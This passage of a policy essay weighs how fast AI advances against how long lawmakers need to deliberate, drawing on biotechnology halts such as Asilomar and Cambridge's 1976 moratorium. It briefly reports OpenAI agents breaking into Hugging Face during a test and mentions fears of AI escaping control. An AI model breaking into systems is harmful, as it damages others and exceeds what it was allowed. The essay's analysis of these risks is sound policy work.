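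Models also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates from METR's benchmark are more than thirty times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's estimates implied.

OpenAI's progress looks faster at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months. Both accounts can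 be right, because an agent may complete some long tasks before it becomes dependable on short ones.

About ten years passed between the first recombinant DNA, in the early 1970s, and the approval of human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. Patients could not use the insulin until a regulator had approved it. Amodei estimates that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. OpenAI did not need such approval to release ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022.

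People adopted ChatGPT very quickly. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over a billion by late August 2026, according to OpenAI figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it (Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026)).

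Companies have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census Bureau survey figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Adoption seldom follows a straight line, so this could happen much sooner or much later.

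The speed of harm is harder to measure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a little over three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. In 1974, biologists feared that an engineered microbe might escape and spread, but this had not happened when the federal guidelines came out two years later. The worst fears about AI have not come true either, and people disagree about how soon they might. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls his view an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

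### Two, six and twelve years in doublings

The table shows how many times the length of task a model can do would double in two, six and twelve years if it kept doubling while a legislature deliberated. These periods are roughly the lags of the Warnock report, the West German statute and the British Act. The doubling times used, four and seven months, are the rounded ends of METR's range.

| Lag | Doublings, one every four months | Growth in task length | Doublings, one every seven months | Growth in task length |
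|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times | About 3 | About 11 times |
| 6 years | 18 | About 260,000 times | About 10 | About 1,250 times |
| 12 years | 36 | About 69 billion times | About 21 | About 1.6 million times |

This illustrates the mismatch between the two kinds of pace and is not a forecast. Thirty-six doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that would take a person more than 30 million years of full-time work, which does not meaningfully describe any task. Nobody knows when the trend will change, and a horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as useful or as dangerous.

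The table also shows that a modest disagreement about the doubling time leads to an enormous difference in projected task length over a long lag. After two years, the faster trend gives tasks about six times as long as the slower one, and after twelve years about 44,000 times as long. A legislature could plan for the range of outcomes after two years, but not after twelve.

Shorter periods are still awkward for anyone drafting a law. The safety duties in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, enough time for nine doublings on the faster trend and about five on the slower one.

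### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a technology only before they know what to change. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct once they had learned more.

Speed makes the dilemma worse by shortening the period in which a government knows enough to act and can still act easily. Suppose a technology's effects become clear three years after its launch and people come to depend on it after nine. The government has six years in between, enough to pass a law that takes four. If both happen three times as fast, the effects are clear after one year and people depend on the technology after three. The government then has only two years, so the same law arrives two years after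 people have come to depend on the technology.

Amodei made a similar argument about Congress in his June 2026 essay. He accepts that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But he argues that AI can turn into a different kind of thing in the several years Congress can take to act. A few years ago, most politicians saw AI as another consumer app. He now compares it to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block their release. He says later systems may be more like nuclear material and could need much stricter rules.

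On this view, a slow legislature risks passing a law suited to the previous kind of AI. Amodei thought in June that the first official steps were already at least a year behind the technology. His proposal does not fully solve the problem. He wants laws only for the dangers now emerging, with preparations to respond faster to later ones, but if Congress needs several years for each response, the next law could be late too. He hopes that public concern will make politicians act much faster than usual, and his later essays on pacing ask developers to give politicians more time.

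Amodei also has a practical reason for distrusting detailed rules. He says Anthropic learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a rigid list of requirements for future models can direct nearly all the compliance work to things that hardly matter while leaving out large risks. Congress would find it much harder to amend a statute than a company would to rewrite its own policy. Amodei runs one of the companies that such a statute would govern, so he has an interest in flexible rules. But Collingridge, who had no such interest, also recommended them, and Britain took that approach in 1990 when it let ministers adjust the permitted purposes of embryo research by regulation.

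### When speed changes the time needed

Faster development of a technology leaves less time to deliberate about it, as when the maker of the mood-reading headset hired more engineers. But speed does not by itself make deliberation take longer, because a witness needs as much time to give evidence about AI as about embryos.

The time available to deliberate on AI may have shrunk in this way in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an eleven-week investigation at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI models.

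Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work on the AI Futures Project, which tries to predict when AI will take over AI research. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect that during 2027 a company will have AI systems so good that it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the systems. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave this only an even chance before 2029. Nothing about Congress had changed, but by their estimate the time available had shrunk to about a year at most.

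That estimate depends heavily on evidence the public cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. A forecast of 2027 is a reason to prepare for having very little time, but it is too uncertain to treat as a known date when calculating how much more time is needed.

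Speed can lengthen deliberation only indirectly, when a new capability reopens a settled question. The EU's AI Act is a likely example. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as national governments were finishing their position, and negotiators then had to settle a subject that hardly anyone had raised at the start. The final Act included duties for developers of general-purpose models. It was signed nineteen months after ChatGPT's release, though nobody can say how many of those months were due to ChatGPT.

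Faster AI development could make deliberation take longer. A hypothetical committee has two years of work to do and must redo three months of it whenever a new generation of models arrives. If a generation arrives every year, the committee loses a quarter of its time and needs about 32 months. If one arrives every six months, it loses half its time and needs about four years. If one arrives every three months, the rework takes all its time and it never finishes.

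Biotechnology law also had to deal with new capabilities, but they arrived further apart than they do in AI. Scientists derived the first human embryonic stem cells eight years after the British Act, and Britain then took a little over two years to adjust its rules. In AI, several new generations of models might appear in two years, before a committee has dealt with the first.

Whether a new model reopens a question depends on how the law frames the question. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and financial damage, and a threshold such as fifty deaths still applies when models become more capable. A list of forbidden abilities would need revising each time a model gained an unforeseen one. A limit on the computing used in training falls between these, because developers may find ways to reach a dangerous ability with less of it. Legislatures can therefore avoid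 some of the effects of rapid development by regulating outcomes and procedures rather than particular abilities.

Some decisions about AI have to be revisited when new models gain new abilities. People who decided in 2023 that AI was a harmless writing aid might reasonably want to reconsider once it could break into computer systems. In such cases, slowing development both gives people more time to deliberate and reduces the time they need, because new models interrupt them less often. Supporters of a slowdown can reasonably count both effects, but they have to say which settled questions the next models would reopen.

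### Fast capability and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people who talk about AI's speed overestimate how soon it will change society. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies, rather than to a separate species. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to buy the software, train the nurses and decide who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. They think such changes usually take decades to spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

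Commenting on METR's new tests in November 2026, Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. He welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Much of what hospitals and ministries do is open-ended, so this weakness would help explain why adoption lags behind test scores.

ChatGPT has spread quickly, but it has not yet changed most workplaces very much. Its billion weekly users include people who ask it only one question a week. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the change could take a century. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, only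 37 per cent of respondents said that AI was adding to their company's operating profit.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have more time to decide what AI should do in schools, hospitals and banks than the capability figures suggest. A law passed after the first uses can still govern most of the later ones, as British fertility law did. A delay of six or even twelve years on these questions might not be a disaster.

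Slow adoption is much less reassuring about frontier development. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test of an unreleased model, so the danger did not depend on how many people had adopted the model. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were also unreleased. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, hospitals may take decades to change their habits without delaying that research.

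A defender of the slow view can answer that AI research is also a messy human activity, and that AI companies will meet the same obstacles. OpenAI's figures give this some support. Its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work. But success rates on longer research tasks rose sharply within seven months, so these obstacles may not last as long in an AI company as in a hospital.

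### Adoption during a pause

A pause on new frontier models would not stop people from adopting the models that already exist. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising at the rate the Census Bureau has recently recorded, it would go from 22 to 34 per cent during a two-year pause. Workers could still lose jobs to existing models, and schools would still have to decide how to handle homework.

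Companies can also make existing models more useful by connecting them to other services. OpenAI sells personal agents called dots, which it introduced in September 2026. Mediasat reports that OpenAI has since let dots sign in to a user's website accounts and pay for purchases that the user confirms. A rule that only stopped companies from training larger models would probably not prevent most changes of this kind.

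During a pause in new models, legislators could study how one generation of models affects jobs and schools without having to revise their conclusions for the next. That would ease the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the lack of knowledge about a technology's effects. The second half, the difficulty of controlling a technology once it is widely used, would get worse because more firms and families would come to depend on the existing models every month.

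A pause would therefore do little about many of the effects that voters already notice, as its opponents argue. This objection is weaker against people who want a pause because they fear the next models, since a pause would stop those models. Anyone who wants the public to decide AI's place in work and education before it becomes settled would also need limits on use. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, so such limits would take something away from far more people than a ban on embryo research would have in 1985.

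## Few developers and rival states

A halt to frontier training would directly stop work at only a handful of companies. Alberto, who writes the AI newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress and that the others will find it hard to catch up. Every company at the frontier also needs large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce. In the 1970s, by contrast, many university laboratories worked on recombinant DNA, and the field would hardly have slowed if one of them had stopped.

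This difference could make AI easier or harder to govern than biotechnology was. A government has only a few developers to supervise, but they are rich enough to resist it. The leading developers are American, and many American politicians think China would overtake the United States during a pause.

### Grants, chips and inspectors

Although the biologists worked in many places, the NIH paid for most of the research that its 1976 guidelines covered. NIH (1976) applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from 23 June, the day it announced them. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, also persuaded President Ford to set up a committee of federal agencies, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that those agencies agreed to make the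 researchers they funded follow the same guidelines. The government could impose the guidelines on most academic work without a statute because it funded that work.

Companies did not depend on grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, though many followed the guidelines voluntarily. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, started in 1976, the same year as the guidelines. *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, counted more than 100 new biotechnology firms.

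Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, so, as with the biotechnology that NIH rules could not bind, no public funder can control developers by attaching conditions to grants. Controlling the supply of chips is a partial substitute. The US Commerce Department already restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 it added limits on renting computing power in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that controlled chips at home in the same way could stop a training run without entering a laboratory. But the current US rules apply to foreign buyers, and extending them to American companies would probably require a new law.

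A small number of companies is also easier to inspect. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside each frontier company. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and could see most of what the company's own risk staff can. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. The NIH could not have put an inspector in every laboratory that cloned a gene, so it relied on a safety committee at each university.

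Concentration also makes independent evidence harder to get. In the 1970s a biologist who doubted the official account of a risk could often do a similar experiment. An AI researcher outside the leading companies cannot examine their unreleased models, and building a comparable one would be very expensive. Anthropic, for example, redacted key evidence from METR's report on its research. A legislative committee might therefore spend months negotiating for facts that Warnock's committee could get by writing to a professor, which could lengthen deliberation. Permanent evaluators would help only if they could report what they found.

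### Lobbying and election money

Large companies can also pay for lobbying to delay a law. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many other issues, so only part of its total concerns AI.

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who oppose what it sees as excessive AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The British campaign for embryo research, by comparison, began with three Cambridge researchers writing to MPs and newspapers.

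The companies' record so far is mixed. New York passed the RAISE Act over the industry's objections, and attempts at federal preemption have failed. The companies did better in California, where the law that passed was narrower than the first bill. Spending seems to change bills more reliably than it defeats them, but opponents who want only delay do not need to defeat a bill. In the case of the FRONTIER Act, they need only keep it in committee until the session ends.

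Some of the same companies are asking for regulation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, and Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Critics suspect that established developers want rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. The June draft of the federal bill gives that suspicion little support, because its main safety duties applied only to companies earning more than $500 million a year. A simpler commercial motive is that one national standard costs less to follow than fifty state ones. A company can also sincerely support a law and still spend months contesting its definitions.

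Most of this affects how long deliberation takes without changing how long it needs to take. Hearing the companies' evidence does add to the time needed, because they know more than anyone about how their systems work, and a committee has to hear from them however much they spend on elections.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They signed it seventeen days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

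Biologists in the 1970s probably could not have reached an agreement so quickly, because it would have involved hundreds of people with no chief executive to sign for them. Britain's voluntary licensing of IVF clinics took almost five months to set up, even though two institutions did most of the work. Interim rules can therefore come sooner when few organizations are involved.

Having few developers also makes a breach more serious. If one British clinic ignored the Voluntary Licensing Authority, the others still had outside supervision, but a single AI company that ignored the accord might be training the most capable model in the world. One person can also defy a field spread across many labs, as a Chinese scientist did with the gene-edited babies born in 2018, but he accounted for far less of the field's work than the third or half that one AI company might.

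The NIH could withhold a grant from a laboratory that broke its guidelines. The accord has no equivalent penalty, and internal controls and audits do not in themselves limit how fast a company develops new models. The accord is therefore an interim rule about safety practices, and it gives a legislature no extra time unless an audit leads a company to hold something back.

### The biotechnology race

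American politicians also worried about losing the country's lead in biotechnology. House and Senate committees asked for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 study, which found that the United States led the world in the science and in selling products based on it, but that its lead was "not assured". It named Japan as the likely main competitor, followed by West Germany, Britain, Switzerland and France.

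Japan's trade ministry had declared 1981 the year of biotechnology. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Is Racing to Catch Up, Pass the U.S* reports that the ministry's biotechnology budget for 1985 was 40 per cent higher than two years earlier. In one case of espionage, a Bulgarian diplomat left Japan in a hurry after trying to get secret data from a Japanese company. But the ministry's biotechnology budget was still only $17 million, and the whole Japanese government probably spent no more than $60 million a year on biotechnology research, at most a tenth of the American figure.

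Japanese companies became competent rivals but never leading ones. In *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991), the Office of Technology Assessment still ranked the United States first, though it again warned of threats to that position, including regulatory delays at home (Eisner, *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology*). The case shows that politicians can overestimate how close a rival is, but it does not show that a leader can regulate strictly and stay ahead, because the United States had no recombinant DNA statute during this period.

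By 1984 all six countries in the study had guidelines for recombinant DNA research. Those of Japan, the feared rival, were the strictest, and America's were the most permissive. The study ranked safety regulation as only moderately important to a country's competitive position, behind finance, research funding and trained staff. Governments had already relaxed their guidelines considerably, partly because the accidents that people feared had not happened. Competition probably contributed too, as it did when Germany revised its Genetic Engineering Act in 1993 to avoid putting its industry at a disadvantage. In both cases competitive pressure weakened existing rules and did not change how long the original deliberation took.

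Stem cell research provides better evidence on whether limits drive work abroad. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. A few weeks earlier, Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell biologist in San Francisco, had announced that he was moving to Cambridge, England, where the rules were more favourable. One scientist's move is weak evidence, but Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared the number of American publications in the field with the number they would have expected without the policy.

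*Growing Stem Cells* (2012) estimates that American stem cell research output fell 35 to 40 per cent short of expected levels after President Bush restricted federal funding. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities, and those who worked with foreign partners, led the recovery that followed. A country that limits research can therefore fall behind quickly and still recover. But Bush did not ban the research, so scientists could turn to private donors and, after a vote in 2004, to $3 billion from California. A ban on training frontier AI models would leave American developers no such alternative at home.

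Restrictions on AI would also be harder to escape by moving abroad. Pedersen needed a laboratory and a visa, whereas an AI company would need new data centres, a great deal of electricity and chips that American officials might refuse to let it export. Some researchers could leave at once, but moving the equipment would take longer. The more immediate danger is that developers already abroad would carry on.

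### Washington and Beijing

Speaker Mike Johnson makes this argument against a moratorium. In September 2026 he said that "China will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also wanted to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" from Congress (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said a moratorium would give up the country's competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

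Johnson's objection is stronger against a halt than against regulation. If American companies stop training and Chinese ones continue, the American lead shrinks. But Congress can hold hearings and write an audit law while training goes on, and a company loses little time by publishing a safety plan. The objection therefore gives Congress no reason to slow its deliberation or forgo it.

The Trump administration treats the American lead in AI as a matter of security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Japanese insulin raised no such fear in the 1980s, so falling behind in AI is more dangerous than falling behind in biotechnology was. To decide whether a pause would be worth that risk, the administration also has to consider attacks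 by American systems, such as the one on Hugging Face.

The Chinese response to Amodei's call for a slowdown was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for controlling atomic energy on much the same grounds. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter limits on chip exports. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. A Chinese official could reasonably take this to mean that China would be negotiating after it had already lost.

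The United States and China have still been talking about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They announced the arrangement at a second summit, in Washington in September, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next exchange was due by November. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

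On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rules on remote access to chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, where Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

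No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The chip dispute was still unresolved, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but after six months of talks the two governments had announced no limit on how fast either country develops AI.

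Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can currently achieve together. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A government that expects to win has little reason to accept permanent second place. Amodei would start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and leave a mutual "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves until later. He considers a full global pause unlikely because each side would struggle to verify that the other had stopped.

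### How long a lead would last

Without an agreement, the length of a pause depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a rival will take *g* months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader stops and the rival continues at the same pace, the lead is gone after *g* months.

The leader could slow down instead of stopping. At half speed it loses half a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts 2*g* months. Over that time it delays its own progress by *g* months, the same as if it had stopped. In general, if it runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, the lead lasts *g*/(1 − *s*) months and the leader gives up a share 1 − *s* of its normal progress in that time, so the total delay is always *g* months. A leader that refuses to fall behind can therefore choose how to spread out the delay, but slowing down instead of stopping doesn't increase it.

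The same limit applies to the time available for deliberation. If the leader would have built a dangerous system in a year, the rival will build it in a year plus *g* months. A one-sided pause can therefore delay that system by at most *g* months, even if the leader never resumes.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates partly cover the same models.

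| Estimate of the gap | Lead lasts, if the leader stops | Lead lasts, at half speed | Total delay to the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Chinese models, smallest gap | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Chinese models, average | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Chinese models, largest gap | 14 months | 28 months | 14 months |

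Only the largest of these gaps would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, and it would barely do so. With the average gap, and one year before a dangerous system arrives, a unilateral American pause would give legislators nineteen months in all, one month less than California took to pass its frontier law.

The estimates describe past models, and AI capabilities changed a great deal during 2026. They also compare published models on benchmarks, so they miss unreleased ones. The unreleased models behind Anthropic's faster research suggest that the real American lead could be longer. Politicians' statements don't help much in updating the figure. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China's chips are probably "many years behind", but both have a reason to advertise the lead, and China could be years behind in chips and only months behind in models.

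The assumption that the rival keeps its pace is also doubtful. A follower can copy the leader's published methods, or train its own model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. If the leader stops, the follower eventually runs out of new things to copy. If its pace then fell by half, a seven-month lead would last fourteen months. But a pause could also send investors and researchers to the follower, or lead its government to spend more. At one and a half times its old pace, the follower would close the same gap in less than five months.

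An American company that paused alone would probably lose its lead to another American company well before a Chinese one caught up. A law that stopped all American companies together would let the pause last until a foreign rival caught up. Domestic legislation can therefore lengthen a feasible pause even without a treaty, which is one reason Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate. He notes that some kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

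Amodei's plan to widen the lead first would raise *g*, so two extra years of lead would allow a pause two years longer. But if the forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 are right, a lead built over three to five years would come too late. Tighter chip rules may also make a joint pause less likely. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures after the November restrictions, days before the two presidents met to promise more cooperation on AI.

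How much the loss of a lead matters depends on what a person fears. For someone like Johnson, who wants the United States to stay ahead, a pause does harm from its first day because it shrinks the lead. He might want to keep three months of a seven-month lead, which leaves four for the pause. Someone who thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI would escape anybody's control cares less about which country builds it. That person would value a seven-month delay, but a one-sided pause can't delay such an AI any longer than that, because by then a rival will have caught up.

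### Competition and the time needed

The company that makes the mood-reading headset planned to start selling it in three years, while the inquiry, consultation and bill would take four. Suppose a foreign company is building a similar headset and is six months behind. If the government makes the domestic company wait a year, the company will lose its lead halfway through. The government may shorten the pause to protect that lead. The inquiry, consultation and bill will still take four years, because foreign competition doesn't change how many people the government must hear from or how hard the subject is.

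AI competition likewise limits how long a country can hold a pause, but it has little bearing on how long deliberation needs. Even if Johnson is right about China, a good AI law could still take three years to write. Congress would then have to choose between rushing its deliberation and finishing after the systems arrive, unless China stopped too.

Competition can slightly increase the time needed. A legislature worried about China also has to consider export controls, model theft and how to verify a treaty. International talks add further work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could operate, each country would need a domestic system that required AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

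## What happened when biotechnology work was halted for deliberation

For most of the years that governments spent on biotechnology law, clinics kept treating infertile couples and companies kept planning factories. But sometimes biologists or governments stopped part of the work so that people could decide what to do about it. These halts are the closest precedents for a pause on frontier AI. Vermeer notes that recent calls to suspend some AI research resemble earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments.

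| Halt | What stopped | Who imposed it | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | A few types of experiment | Scientists, voluntarily | No date, but a conference was due in early 1975 | 7 months | The Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules |
| Fetal research, United States, July 1974 to May 1975 | Federally funded research on live fetuses before or after an abortion | Congress | Until a new commission reported | 10 months | The commission's report |
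| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, Massachusetts, July 1976 to February 1977 | The riskier experiments | City council | 3 months | 7 months | A city ordinance |
| IVF research, United States, 1980 to June 1993 | Federal funding | Health department, by disbanding the board that had to review grants | None | About 13 years | Congress removed the review rule |
| Fetal tissue transplants, United States, March 1988 to January 1993 | Federal funding for work with tissue from induced abortions | Health department | No date | 4 years 10 months | A new president lifted it |
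| Modified crops, European Union, October 1998 to May 2004 | New approvals | Several national governments, by blocking them | Until new rules on labelling and tracing | 5 years 7 months | The Commission approved a type of maize |
| Modified organisms, New Zealand, June 2000 to October 2001 | Most applications for field tests and releases | Industry and researchers, by agreement with the government | 14½ months | 16½ months | The government's response to a Royal Commission |
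| Modified organisms, New Zealand, October 2001 to October 2003 | Most applications for release | Parliament | 2 years | 2 years | Automatic expiry |
| Modified crops, Switzerland, since November 2005 | Commercial growing | Voters, in a referendum | 5 years | 21 years so far | Still in force |
| H5N1 bird flu, January 2012 to January 2013 | One line of research | Researchers, voluntarily | 60 days | 1 year | The researchers ended it after some governments had set conditions |
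| Gain-of-function research, United States, October 2014 to December 2017 | New federal funding for some work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | White House | Until a new policy | 3 years 2 months | A new federal review process |

An even earlier halt involved only the laboratory of Paul Berg, the biochemist who had planned the experiment with tumour-virus DNA that first worried his colleagues. According to Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a younger virologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in 1971 to object, and Berg told him to get lost. Berg then consulted friends, lawyers and philosophers, and stopped the work that December. But two other Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, soon found a much simpler way to clone DNA, and Berg said that anybody could now do anything.

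One laboratory's restraint had not held back the field for long, so in 1974 Berg and his colleagues asked all laboratories to stop only the experiments the group thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists work with animal tumour viruses, and work that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The halt lasted until the scientists met at Asilomar seven months later.

### Cambridge and its citizens' board

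In 1976, some Harvard scientists objected to the university's plan for a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The Cambridge city council held two crowded hearings. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The halt covered only experiments that the new federal guidelines assigned to the two most secure types of laboratory, P3 and P4.

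The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed eight residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and two doctors, to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. He explained his choice in a letter of 6 August, City of Cambridge (1976). He had decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also decided against a panel of scientists because he thought few who knew the subject still had an open mind.

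The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. None of its members had done biological research. They recommended letting P3 work go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra precautions, chiefly that researchers use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rules strict enough for P4 experiments. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed it, praised the board.

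By then the council had extended the halt by three months, to 7 January 1977. The Harvard Crimson reported that this left only two days to consider the recommendations. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked for another 90 days and got 30. On 7 February the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments, required each institution's safety committee to include a resident with no ties to the institution, and let the city fine violators $200 a day or close their laboratories. Unlike the federal guidelines, it also applied to company laboratories.

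The halt lasted 215 days. Sullivan took 30 days to choose the board, the board took 137 to submit its report, and the city took 48 to turn the report into law. Nearly two-thirds of the time went to the inquiry, and little of the rest was idle. Britain, by contrast, spent more than half of the time between Warnock's appointment and the 1990 Act waiting and drafting.

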